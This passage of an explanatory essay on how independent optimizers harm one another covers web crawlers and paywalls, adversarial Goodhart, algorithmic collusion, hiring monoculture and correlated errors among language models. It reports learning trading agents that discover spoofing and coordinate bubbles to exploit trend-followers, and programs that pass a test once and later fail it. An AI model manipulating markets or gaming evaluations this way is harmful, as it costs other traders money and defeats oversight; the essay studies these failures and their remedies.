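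Other sites make each visitor's browser solve a computing puzzle before it can open a page. Anubis, a free program that sets these puzzles, had nearly 200,000 downloads when 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* described it. The puzzle is meant to take little computing for one reader but a lot for a company collecting millions of pages. However, readers with old phones wait longest, and many bots solve the puzzle anyway. Ryabitsev, posting as monsieuricon, estimated that kernel.org still received about 7 million bot requests a day, although Anubis and other filters were stopping about 45% of all requests.

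Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. A less strict option is to charge per crawl, so that a crawler's operator gets the content only by paying the site's price. *terms.txt* proposes a common protocol for giving consent and paying. In the server example, an ideal price would change with the load, because one more request a second adds about 0.02 seconds of waiting for the other users at 50% load and 49 seconds at 98%. A flat price per page would charge crawlers the same at quiet times as during a rush.

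Large AI companies could afford such fees more easily than students or small archives. Google might avoid them altogether, because its crawler collects pages for both search and AI, and Google sends sites roughly 88% of their referral visitors. A site that blocked the crawler because Google refused to pay would risk losing most of those visitors.

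## When independent optimizers start exploiting one another

Optimizers can share a system for years without any of them benefiting from the harm they cause each other. A crawler's owner, for example, gains nothing when a website slows down, and would collect its pages faster if the site could handle the load. Exploitation starts when one optimizer finds an action that improves its own score only because another optimizer's metric is wrong. It will then tend to repeat the action, even if it has no model of why the action works and its designer never intended it.

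### Ignoring, adapting and exploiting

Suppose a thinly traded stock is worth $100 a share, and buying a share raises the price by $1 while selling one lowers it by $1. One investor, a trend-follower, never studies the company, but buys five shares the day after any rise of $10 or more and sells them the day after any fall of $10 or more. It uses a rising price as a proxy metric for good news, which is reasonable as long as big rises mostly come from news.

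On Monday, somebody buys ten shares and pushes the price to $110. A pension fund with money to invest would have bought them whatever the trend-follower did. It is ignoring the trend-follower, and any harm is an accident. A more careful fund has noticed that prices jump the day after a large purchase, so it buys five shares on Monday and five on Tuesday. That fund is adapting. A speculator who buys all ten because the trend-follower will buy next is exploiting the trend-follower.

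| Day | Trade | Price | Average price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Speculator buys 10 | $100 to $110 | $105.00 |
| Tuesday | Trend-follower buys 5 | $110 to $115 | $112.50 |
| Wednesday | Speculator sells 10 | $115 to $105 | $110.00 |
| Thursday | Trend-follower sells 5 | $105 to $100 | $102.50 |

The speculator makes $50, the trend-follower loses $50, and the price ends where it started.

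One test is to ask whether a party would still choose the same act if the other's metric or model were different. Suppose the trend-follower switched to reading the company's accounts. The pension fund would still buy its ten shares on Monday. The careful fund would go back to placing a single order, and the speculator wouldn't buy at all, because it would pay $105 a share on average and get $105 back. To tell those two apart, ask who would welcome the switch. It would save the careful fund some trouble and cost the speculator its income. (An informed seller who undercuts an oblivious one is near the line, since it profits from a mistake but would charge the same if its rival's high price reflected high costs.)

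All three buyers want to make money, so one can start exploiting another without changing its goal. But this requires the trend-follower's error to recur often enough for someone to learn from it, the speculator's trades to affect the data the trend-follower uses, and the $50 to exceed the trading fees.

### Finding a victim by trial and error

A program can learn the speculator's trick without a model of trend-followers. Q-learning, the method from the pricing experiments, stores an estimate of the profit that will follow each action in each situation. After an action, the program moves that estimate part of the way towards the profit it just made plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation.

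Suppose the program moves each number halfway toward its new target, all the numbers start at zero, and it happens to buy on Monday and sell on Wednesday. The $50 profit raises the value of selling to 25. The next time the program buys, the value of buying rises to 12.5, because buying now leads to a sale valued at 25. After four rounds, buying is worth 34.4 and selling 46.9, and both are approaching 50. The program now buys on purpose, but only in the sense that it has learned to value buying for the profit that follows, and nothing in its table refers to another trader.

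*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether this could happen with spoofing. Its simulated stock market had 1,010 ordinary traders, ten of which predicted short-term price moves by reading the waiting orders. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand that bought shares, placed buy orders just below the market price to suggest demand, waited for others to bid the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. The ten order readers lost money, while the other thousand traders did better than before, presumably because the order readers had been exploiting them.

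Byrd then replaced the handwritten program with one that used Q-learning. Its reward was its trading profit, minus a small cost for each request to the exchange. It discovered spoofing by itself and settled on it as the most profitable strategy.

This is good evidence that a program designed only to make a profit can learn to manipulate a market. It is weaker evidence about how often that would happen, because Byrd gave the program a short list of actions that included every step of spoofing. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) also describes learning traders that found a manipulation rule nobody had programmed. As its title indicates, the cycles depended on how the size of a trade affects the price.

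### Adversarial Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure adversarial Goodhart, in which one party uses another's predictable optimization for its own ends. Manheim gives the example of electricity markets that set prices by a known formula. A power plant's owner can schedule maintenance so that the formula produces prices that suit the owner, as Enron legally did.

How capable an optimizer must be to exploit another evidently depends on how easy the other is to fool. Researchers have sometimes assumed that only very capable AI could do this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models trained against an imperfect measure of quality, left adversarial Goodhart aside because its models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. Byrd's much simpler program found such a strategy the same year.

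Manheim describes two small models of the process. In one, adversarial goal poisoning, the victim's metric is its goal plus noise, and the opponent knows which cases are noisy. Suppose the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the victim keeps the top-scoring 10% of cases. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the cases it keeps average 1.96 on the metric and 1.57 on the goal. If the opponent steers the victim towards cases where the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the metric average doubles to 3.92 while the goal average halves to 0.78.

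The other model, adversarial optimization theft, is harder to detect:

- victim's metric = victim's goal + X
- opponent's metric = opponent's goal × X

Here X is something that the victim's metric counts by mistake. Suppose shoppers want good products and choose by star rating, but ratings also reflect how photogenic a product is. The shop wants to sell products that pay it a high commission. Quality, photogenic appeal (X) and commission are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a commission of −1 is low.

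The shop adopts commission × X as its metric. A higher commission raises this metric among photogenic products and lowers it among plain ones. Over all products the two effects cancel, so the metric is uncorrelated with commission. This requires the average of X to be zero. Manheim allows any average, μ, but the covariance between the opponent's metric and its goal is μ times the variance of the goal, so it is zero only when μ is 0.

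Shoppers then choose products with high ratings, which tend to be photogenic, and the cancellation fails.

| Products that shoppers choose | Average X | Correlation between the shop's metric and commission |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top half by rating | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.85 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.93 |

To profit from this, the shop removes every product for which commission × X is negative. This leaves the catalogue's average commission unchanged, so an auditor who checks for a bias towards high commissions finds none. But when shoppers choose the top tenth by rating, about 95% of their choices are photogenic, and the average commission on them is 0.72 standard deviations above normal. If shoppers could judge quality directly, the shop would gain nothing by removing those products.

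The shoppers in this version still get quality 1.24 standard deviations above average, even though the shop has used their effort to serve its own goal. They lose only if the higher commissions raise prices or the shop's goal conflicts with theirs in some other way.

### A random seller and a learning rival

A party can rely on another's decision rule without exploiting it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied a seller that commits to a no-regret algorithm. Over time, such an algorithm earns at least about as much as the best fixed price would have. A second seller then looks for a profitable response.

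In the simplest market, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to $1 and buys from the cheaper one. Competition would normally push the price down to almost nothing. Suppose, however, that one seller learns what to charge while the other ignores its rival and picks a random price between $0 and $1 each day. If the learning seller charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) a day on average. It learns to charge 50 cents, which earns it an average of 25 cents a day. The random seller is cheaper half the time and earns an average of 12.5 cents a day, so the buyer pays 37.5 cents on average.

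The random seller can do better by favouring high prices. Suppose its chance of charging at least p is 1/(e × p) for any p from 1/e to 1, where e is about 2.718. It charges the full dollar 37% of the time. The learning seller earns an average of 1/e, or 37 cents, at any price in that range, so a slight adjustment to the random seller's pricing is enough to lead the learning seller to charge just under a dollar. Both sellers then earn about 37 cents on average, and the buyer pays about 74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found approximately this result numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They proved a much weaker result for every no-regret algorithm, in which random pricing guarantees a profit of only about 1% of a monopolist's revenue.

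The random seller's strategy works because of how its rival learns, but a price just below a dollar is the rival's best reply, and the rival earns far more than it would under competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore deny that one seller is exploiting the other. Each has adapted to the other, and the buyer pays higher prices as a result.

If both sellers use stricter algorithms, called no-swap-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. Jason Hartline would ban every other type, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. That would outlaw the random seller, which never threatens anyone or even looks at its rival's price. Aaron Roth, who worked on the random-pricing result, told the magazine that one way for a seller to have regret is to be "kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal.

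### Speculators that lead trend-followers on

Trend-followers lose money in simulations from the Wharton School. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes two sets of experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which several Q-learning programs traded on private information about an asset's value.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2023) reports that in one set of simulations, trading programs learned to trade on their information less aggressively than competitors normally would, which made all of them more money, "without agreement, communication, or intent". When there was little random trading, each program held back because aggressive trades had set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot, the programs had given up on aggressive trading after some bad luck, which Goldstein calls "artificial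 stupidity". Collusion did not appear at levels in between. The programs were adapting to one another, but other traders got a less liquid market and less informative prices.

In the other set, the programs could plan ahead and the market included trend-followers. When an asset's true value rose, the programs bought enough to push the price well above it. The trend-followers joined in, and the programs sold as the price returned to the true value. This is the same trick that earned $50 in the example, but several speculators carried it out together.

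A group of speculators has two problems that a single speculator doesn't. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains that members no longer have an incentive to keep to the plan once a bubble has formed, and that it is hard to punish a member who deviated if no large bubble forms. The planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, and learned to create and exploit bubbles when trend-following was strong. Programs that only reacted to past results did not. Byrd's program also lacked a planning module but still learned to spoof, probably because spoofing takes only one trader and makes a profit within a few steps.

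Goldstein considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets because a program, unlike a human volunteer, can't distinguish an experiment from the real thing. That removes one common worry about experiments, but a bigger one is that what a learning program discovers depends on the market around it, and this market was simulated. Real trend-followers who kept losing to the same pattern might change their rule or run out of money, and either would reduce the profit from exploiting them.

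### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had described a similar danger two years earlier. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he imagined two trading programs. One, Val, estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. Many programs like Val could make the same mistakes, borrow more as their profits shrank and sell together in a crisis. That would be accidental steering, much like what happened in August 2007.

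Flo studies the other traders, including their orders, habits and limits. A sudden wave of selling hurts Val, but Flo may learn that it profits most during these waves and then learn to make them bigger. People might not notice this behaviour on an ordinary day, because it would appear only during a shock. Hall also warned that learning programs can influence what other programs learn, which researchers call opponent shaping, so a program that passed a test once might fail it later.

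Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said nothing like it was visible in markets at the time. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank still saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall has since warned again that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

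The Bank is testing for herding, which is Val's failure. Such a test could miss a single program like Flo that behaves differently from the herd and makes money by driving it. To find one, Hall suggested testing programs alongside other learning programs, under extreme conditions, and looking for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks.

### Whether intent matters

Many people would say that a program which stumbles on a profitable pattern isn't exploiting anyone, because exploitation requires intent. American law takes roughly this view of spoofing. Byrd explains that the law applies only when traders place orders they already mean to withdraw before anyone can accept them. The regulator's guidance also excludes merely reckless trading, so a program that learned to spoof by accident might not break the law.

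The rule requires intent because honest traders also cancel orders when prices move, and a cancelled order looks the same whatever the reason for it. Without that requirement, the law could punish people for ordinary trading.

Intent also matters for blame. A designer whose profit-seeking program unexpectedly starts spoofing is less culpable than Navinder Sarao, who placed orders he meant to cancel. That excuse no longer holds once the firm finds out what its program is doing and leaves it running. Hall believes that a firm's trading managers are responsible for its algorithms' conduct, and that unpredictability is no defence for someone who chose to use a complex model.

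But intent is a poor guide to whether to stop the behaviour. The order readers in Byrd's market would lose money to a spoofing program whether a person wrote its strategy or the program learned it. Goldstein argues that rules based on communication or intent will miss manipulation by algorithms that neither communicate nor intend to manipulate.

The test from the trading example could supply some of the missing evidence. Investigators can't rerun a human trader's career in a different market, but they can put a trading program in a simulation where nobody reads the waiting orders and let it continue learning. If it stops placing the orders it used to cancel, their purpose was to mislead. The program must keep learning during the test because one with fixed habits would place the same orders even after they stopped being profitable.

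### When better information helps the exploiter

The agents in Manheim's threshold model only needed to see the total and the limit in order to stop harming themselves. But if somebody published the trend-follower's rule, a speculator would know without trial and error that buying ten shares was enough to trigger it. In the theft model, the opponent chooses its metric after seeing the victim's.

An attacker can also exploit a shared source of information. Byrd's spoofer harmed the traders who read the public list of waiting orders, while those who ignored the list did better. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how a single false post can become a market-wide signal if it reaches enough similar AI trading agents, which all respond with genuine orders.

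Secrecy isn't a general remedy either, because publishing what an exploiter did helps its victims. The trend-follower would have been safer if it had known that a single speculator bought all ten shares, just as readers of a leaderboard can judge a score better if they know how many versions a company tested. But the exploiter benefits when its victims publish how they make decisions. A rule that requires everyone to disclose everything therefore helps both sides, and the more capable party is likely to make better use of it.

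Restraint has a similar limitation. Manheim discusses agents that choose at random among their best options instead of always taking the top one. Such an agent is less likely to overshoot or exploit others, but Manheim warns that choosing this way doesn't protect it from being exploited.

Byrd modified the exploiting program by training a detector on examples of spoofing and using it to reduce either the program's reward for similar behaviour or the chance that the program would choose such behaviour. The program stopped spoofing and remained profitable, but earned less than it could have by spoofing. A firm that used the detector voluntarily would therefore give up money that its rivals could still make. Because the detector learns from examples, it might also miss new forms of manipulation.

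## What the cases share and where they differ

In all eight cases, several parties each raise their own metric, and their actions change something the others rely on. Exploitation probably wasn't necessary in any of them, even in 2010, when Navinder Sarao was placing false orders. The table lists each case under its section heading.

| Case | What each party optimizes | What couples the parties | Sudden or gradual | Who loses | Could one party have seen it coming? | Evidence |
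|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing algorithms that ignore their rivals | Predicted profit | Rivals' prices affect each seller's sales data | Gradual, over several refits | Mostly buyers | Yes, by changing only its own price | Proofs and simulations, little from real markets |
| Similar investment funds selling at once | Returns, within a limit on estimated risk | Prices of shares they all held | Sudden, after years of crowding | The funds and their investors | Partly, but positions were secret | Clear losses, indirect evidence of the cause |
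| The flash crash of 6 May 2010 | A fixed share of volume (the large seller), small holdings (fast traders) | Trading volume and prices | Sudden, within minutes | Probably the large seller, and others who sold cheaply | Unlikely | Detailed records, disputed causes |
| Recommender systems, their users and content creators | Engagement (platforms), reach (creators) | Clicks that train the next model | Gradual | Users, and creators who dislike what they now make | Only with a very large experiment | Good on what people see, weaker on opinions and on creators |
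| Research communities reusing the same benchmarks | Test scores | Published scores and public training data | Gradual | Anyone who relies on the scores | Yes, by making a new test | Strong, and reassuring for image benchmarks but not for SWE-bench Verified |
| AI-generated text and images in web training data | Prediction of collected text | Web pages that models wrote | Gradual, over generations of models | Possibly developers, and users who need rare knowledge | Only with a costly comparison | Strong in experiments, none for deployed models |
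| Learning agents depleting a shared resource | Catch or income | The remaining stock | Gradual, then sudden | The agents themselves | Yes, if it can see the stock | Repeated experiments |
| AI agents overloading shared websites and software projects | Pages collected, reports or code submitted | Server capacity and reviewers' time | Sudden for servers, gradual for reviewers | Hosts, volunteers and other users | Rarely, because only the host sees the load | Good records of the load, less clear how much was accidental |

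### Who loses and what recovers

Parties that harm themselves, such as the hedge funds and fishing fleets, have a reason to change once they find out. Sellers whose shared mistake raises their profits have no such reason as a group, and a crawler's owner loses very little when a website slows down. In those cases somebody else, such as a regulator or the site's host, has to act.

How long the damage lasts also varies widely. Share prices mostly recovered within half an hour in 2010, and a server usually recovers soon after demand falls. Other damage is close to permanent, because a fish stock doesn't come back if no fish are left to breed, and a published test question can't be made secret again. Waiting for signs of trouble is therefore reasonable for a web server but a poor plan for a fishery.

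Where one party could have foreseen the failure, it usually would have had to do something the others weren't doing, such as changing its price alone or collecting new test questions. Testing its own program in isolation would not have been enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly argues that evaluating one AI agent can't show how a larger group of them would develop.

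### Why the benchmarks held up

Image benchmarks are the one case where the theory predicted much more harm than researchers found. A recent experiment suggests that even choosing a model's settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid, does little damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and compared the combination that scored best on separate validation data with the one that scored best on the test.

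Choosing settings on the test set raised scores slightly on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, choosing with and without the test set gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed as long as all of them were tuned the same way, but a team that tunes on the test set still has an unfair advantage over one that doesn't.

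This is good evidence about one team making one round of choices, but weaker evidence about a community that builds on its own published scores for ten years, because the 30 combinations were random and none depended on earlier results.

Similarity among models partly protects a shared test set from the effects of overuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. In most other settings, researchers treat this kind of similarity as a danger.

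### When two firms buy the same algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make everyone fail together, as when a single disease destroys a crop.

Suppose three job candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any employer. Two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor, whose algorithm gives every client the same one. Each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely with a firm's own evaluator and 0.46 times as likely with the algorithm. The algorithm is therefore slightly more accurate, and puts the best candidate first 60% of the time instead of 57%.

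The table shows the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gains by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does. When both buy it, they average 2.236, which is less than the 2.241 they would average with their own evaluators. Separate evaluators do better because one can catch the other's mistake. Both firms overlook the best candidate 12.7% of the time when they share the algorithm and 11.6% when they don't.

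Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if ranking errors meet two conditions, then however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, some algorithm has this effect. This is a social dilemma because a firm would buy the algorithm even if it had seen the whole table.

The loss in this example is only about a quarter of 1%, and later work suggests that small losses are typical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed, although Raghavan also worked on the 2021 paper. They cite a proof that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. They expect the gap to be much smaller outside unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in one model of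 a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

Hedden and Raghavan also reject the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one either way, although they may be different people. Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates, so employers never learn how good the others are.

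These arguments are persuasive about hiring, but they don't apply to the funds of 2007, where the harm came from everyone selling the same shares in the same week. A fund that sells in a hurry lowers the value of what similar funds hold, whereas a firm's bad hire doesn't make its competitor's existing staff less valuable.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies protects against monoculture less well than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but also between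 accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure.

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula used earlier for investment funds, the three provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.21, so they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

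Models' errors are also correlated outside such tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Even so, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

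Correlations between pairs also don't always determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. In one arrangement, either exactly one of them is wrong or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally common. In another, either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally common patterns. Any two models' errors are uncorrelated in both arrangements. But all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions in the first arrangement and on none in the second.

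Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, because accurate models would all disagree with it. Faulty answer keys could also explain some of the errors that Hossain and colleagues' best judges shared.

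The similarity between models evidently depends on the task and on how developers train them, so it isn't an unavoidable result of progress. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, though a group of less accurate models had an average correlation of 0.90. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to questions with many valid answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. Several companies' models had become more conformist with each release, but the newest generation of Claude had become less so.

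Monoculture does not explain all eight cases. It fits the hedge funds well, as it does the fishing agents that each took exactly a fifth of the lake. But the large seller and the fast traders of 2010 followed quite different rules from each other, as did the two Amazon booksellers. In the web data case, similarity between models is partly a result of the coupling. Similarity between models also made the benchmarks more reliable. In most of these cases, monoculture makes an existing coupling more dangerous by removing the chance that one party's error will offset another's.

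### Whether accidental steering is a separate category

A sceptic could say that accidental steering is just a new name for something economists have long studied, either externalities or coordination failures. An externality is a cost that one party's actions impose on others who had no part in the decision. Manheim's paper partly supports the sceptic's view, since it gives overfishing across several regions as an example of accidental steering and then calls it "this type of coordination failure". Hammond and colleagues instead classify the depletion of a common resource as conflict, because the parties want different things.

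Several cases support the sceptic. Buyers bear nearly all the harm from oblivious pricing, and volunteers bear much of the harm from automated bug reports, so both cases involve externalities. Operators who deliberately have their crawlers evade a site's limits are in a social dilemma, as were the political parties that disliked what Facebook's ranking rewarded but posted it anyway. In all these cases, telling those responsible more about the harm would change little.

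Accidental steering can happen among parties who share a goal and would stop if they knew they were doing it. Benchmarks are the closest real example. The programmers who published their fixes, the makers of SWE-bench Verified and the companies that trained on public code could all benefit from a test that measured programming ability. The fishing agents are another example, because many of them stopped overfishing after reading one sentence about the consequences. The fund managers who may have been the first to reduce their risk in 2007 did not want a crash either.

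Manheim's post *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* explains why standard theory can miss such cases. Game theory usually assumes that players know one another's objectives, but these failures arise when they don't.

Laboratory experiments with people both support and complicate the distinction. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews games in which players pay to keep their group from crossing a threshold that would cost everyone dearly. Groups that know where the threshold is stay on the safe side, but when its location is uncertain, cooperation collapses and groups almost always cross it. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a known threshold makes the problem one of coordination, while an uncertain one turns it back into a prisoners' dilemma.

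To see why, suppose that five parties each lose 20 if a threshold is crossed, and that taking one more unit earns the taker 0.5. If everyone knows that the next unit will cross the threshold, nobody takes it. But suppose nobody knows where the threshold is, and one more unit raises the chance of crossing it by 1 percentage point. The taker's expected loss is then 0.2, which leaves it with a net gain of 0.3, while the five parties' combined expected loss is 1.0, which leaves them with a net loss of 0.5.

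Missing information can therefore create a social dilemma as well as an accident. The dilemma arises in the example only because the taker keeps the 0.5 for itself. If the parties shared all gains and losses, as the agents in Manheim's threshold model do, they would agree on how much risk to take and nobody would want to exceed it.

Accidental steering is distinct from an externality, but one event can be both. "Externality" describes who bears a harm, and "accidental steering" describes why nobody prevented it. The oblivious sellers fit both descriptions. They harm their buyers, and they would stop charging 35 if each of them understood its market, though not for the buyers' sake.

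The sceptic is right that pure cases are rare among people. Hammond and colleagues point out that two people seldom have exactly the same objectives, while a developer can easily give many AI agents the same goal. The agents that flooded Anthropic's shared job queue are probably closer to Manheim's threshold model than any fishing fleet is.

### Limits on each party

The simplest remedy is to cap what each agent may do. In the threshold model with a threshold of 10, a cap of 2 is safe for five agents because their total can't exceed 10. Six agents at the cap total 12, and the system fails even though they all obeyed the rule. The highest safe cap for n agents is 10/n, or about 1.67 for six, so whoever sets the cap has to know the number of agents and lower the cap whenever another one joins. The cap also wastes capacity when some agents are idle.

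Voluntary restraint, such as picking at random among good options, has a similar weakness. Manheim considers it no defence against systemic failures that arise from interaction. Suppose each agent in the threshold model picks a level at random between 1.6 and 2.0. Five agents always stay within the safe limit of 10, but six do so on average only once in 720 tries.

In some of the cases, the restraint itself helped to cause the failure. The hedge funds' loss limits forced them to sell together. The program that sold futures in 2010 was limited to 9% of the previous minute's volume, so it sold faster when other traders raised that volume by trading its contracts among themselves.

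### Spreading actions out

Dispersal means making the parties act at different times or in different ways. It works best when the harm comes from the parties acting all at once, as in Kohli's simulation, where giving savings agents different safety settings halved their extreme selling. It does much less when the harm depends on the total, since five fleets that fish on different days still empty the lake.

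Even then, taking turns can make a mistake easier to undo. If the agents in the threshold model move one at a time and check the shared goal after each move, the agent that crosses the threshold can undo the loss by itself, without two others having to step back too.

Using different AI models is another kind of dispersal. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority votes became slightly more accurate, rising from 90.0% to 91.5% on one data set and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first data set, however, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, so adding weaker judges for variety can reduce accuracy.

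Leaving the agents to work out how to differ is probably unwise. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models stayed as alike as before even when the game rewarded them for choosing differently, while human players diverged. Someone would have to assign the differences, as Kohli did with the safety settings.

### Pooling what the parties know

If the parties would stop once they knew what they were jointly doing, the obvious remedy is to tell them, for example by publishing the size of a fish stock or testing old models on new questions. The threshold experiments suggest that knowing the total helps most when people also know the limit. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that people take too much from a shared resource when they don't know the limit. Telling people only the probability of each possible limit helped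 in some studies and made no significant difference in others. Pooled information can also help an exploiter.

Parties can pool their judgments as well as their data. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, where each firm's estimate of a candidate included random error. They compared a shared algorithm, separate algorithms, and a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. The averaging algorithm did best, the separate algorithms were close behind, and the ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further back. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error to about a third of that of a single estimate.

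The result depends on the errors being independent, and language models' errors often aren't. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.56, averaging more estimates can never remove more than about a quarter of the typical error. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt whether combining everyone's algorithms would be practical, since someone would have to pay for all the separate data and models.

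### Changing the shared system

The remaining option is to change the system so that it tolerates what the parties do. The five-second halt in 2010 worked without any trader understanding the crash. Charging more to crawl a server when its load is higher would give crawler owners a reason to crawl later, whether or not they cared about the site.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which language models choose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. On the first day, the models' agreement is as extreme as earlier research on monoculture would predict. In the simulation, whether this agreement lasts depends on the market's institutions, not on which models are choosing.

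Only someone with authority over the whole system can change it, and the New York Stock Exchange didn't have that authority in 2010. The web has no equivalent of a stock market regulator. Nobody can change how fast fish breed, although a government can decide who may catch them. The parties also optimize against any new rule, as Facebook found when it replaced one engagement metric with another.
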